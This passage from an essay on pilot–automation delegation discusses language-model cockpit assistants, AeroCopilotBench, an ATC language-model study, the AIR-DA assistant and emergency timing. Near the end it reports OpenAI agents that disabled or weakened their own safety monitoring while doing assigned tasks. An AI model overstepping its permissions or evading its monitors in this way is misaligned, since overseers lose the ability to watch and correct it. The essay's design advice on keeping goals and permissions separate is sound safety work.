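Miller and Parasuraman had warned that people lose the power to delegate when systems adapt by themselves. Battiste's team shared this concern and preferred that people and automation discuss goals explicitly.

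### Instructions in ordinary language

A pilot can use language to ask for something that no play or slider covers, such as "find somewhere with a stroke unit, but not in that crosswind". A language model could turn the sentence into weights and limits for a planner. Pilots repeat clearances back to controllers so that the controller can catch a mistake, but repeating the pilot's sentence would show only that the model had received the words. The pilot could better check the model's interpretation if it displayed the crosswind limit it assumed, the airports that limit ruled out and the proposed route.

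Researchers have begun to test language models in simulated cockpits. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), the model takes the role of the pilot monitoring, the one who is not flying. It receives instructions from the pilot flying, who keeps continuous control of the airplane, and it checks the airplane's systems and operates switches. The simulator defines each component's name and permitted values, and the conditions required for each action to take effect. It also records every step, so an evaluator can see where the model departed from an instruction. In flight, the pilot would have to notice a mistake, such as a wrong switch, while flying the airplane.

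The results for air traffic control are discouraging so far. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models' replies with those of a human controller. The best model scored 0.31 out of 1 for shared wording, though this is an imperfect test because two controllers can give the same safe instruction in different words. More worryingly, an example transcript made eight of the nine models sound more like a controller without improving the scores an automated judge gave them. Fluent phraseology is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood the traffic. The study recommends keeping current models out of the control loop but letting them draft routine messages for controllers.

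How a pilot words a request may also matter a great deal. *Implementation of Human - AI teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which better prompts improved task success by 64% in single-pilot scenarios, and it treats prompt writing as a skill pilots should learn. But a system that works well only with carefully worded requests is badly suited to an emergency, when the pilot may manage only half a sentence.

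A cockpit assistant that processes language can also keep track of what controllers have said, which the FMS cannot do. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed one called AIR-DA that helps pilots follow controllers' instructions and clearances. Twenty-one commercial pilots tried it in a simulator in autumn 2025, according to the German aerospace center (DLR, 2025). CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* lists the study's questions, including how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it and how it affects their workload.

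### Instructing in an emergency

Giving instructions takes time. At 250 knots, an airplane covers almost 3 nautical miles while a pilot spends 40 seconds adjusting weights. The delay matters little in cruise but a great deal near the ground. Calling a play takes only one selection, so a crew could do that first and adjust the weights once the airplane is under control. Meanwhile, the software could prepare the new route without flying it.

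Confirming the goal also takes time, and Woods and Sarter had warned about automation that adds work when a crew is already busy. The system should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does. In the stroke example, with the fuel weight at 0.2, every medical weight above 0.45 leads to City. Asking whether the pilot meant 0.6 or 0.7 would waste time, but asking whether the pilot would accept the crosswind at City would be worthwhile.

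### Instructions read too broadly

A pilot who says "get us on the ground as fast as you can" probably doesn't mean that the software may exceed the flap speed limit or silence the terrain warning. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out assigned tasks (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). The company had not determined whether the agents did this because they followed instructions too zealously (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)).

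Designers can reduce this risk by keeping goals separate from permissions. Similarly, under the ADEPTS framework, an agent should act within the permissions its user has granted and the constraints its designer enforces. In a cockpit, an instruction could change the destination or the priorities, but the pilot would have to take a separate, deliberate action to change which systems the software may operate.

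A system can stay within its permissions and still interpret a request more broadly than the pilot intended. Suppose a pilot asks for a smoother ride and the system, which is allowed to change the route, proposes landing at a different airport to avoid turbulence. The display should mark the new destination as something the pilot did not ask for, and the system should keep the original destination until the pilot accepts the change.
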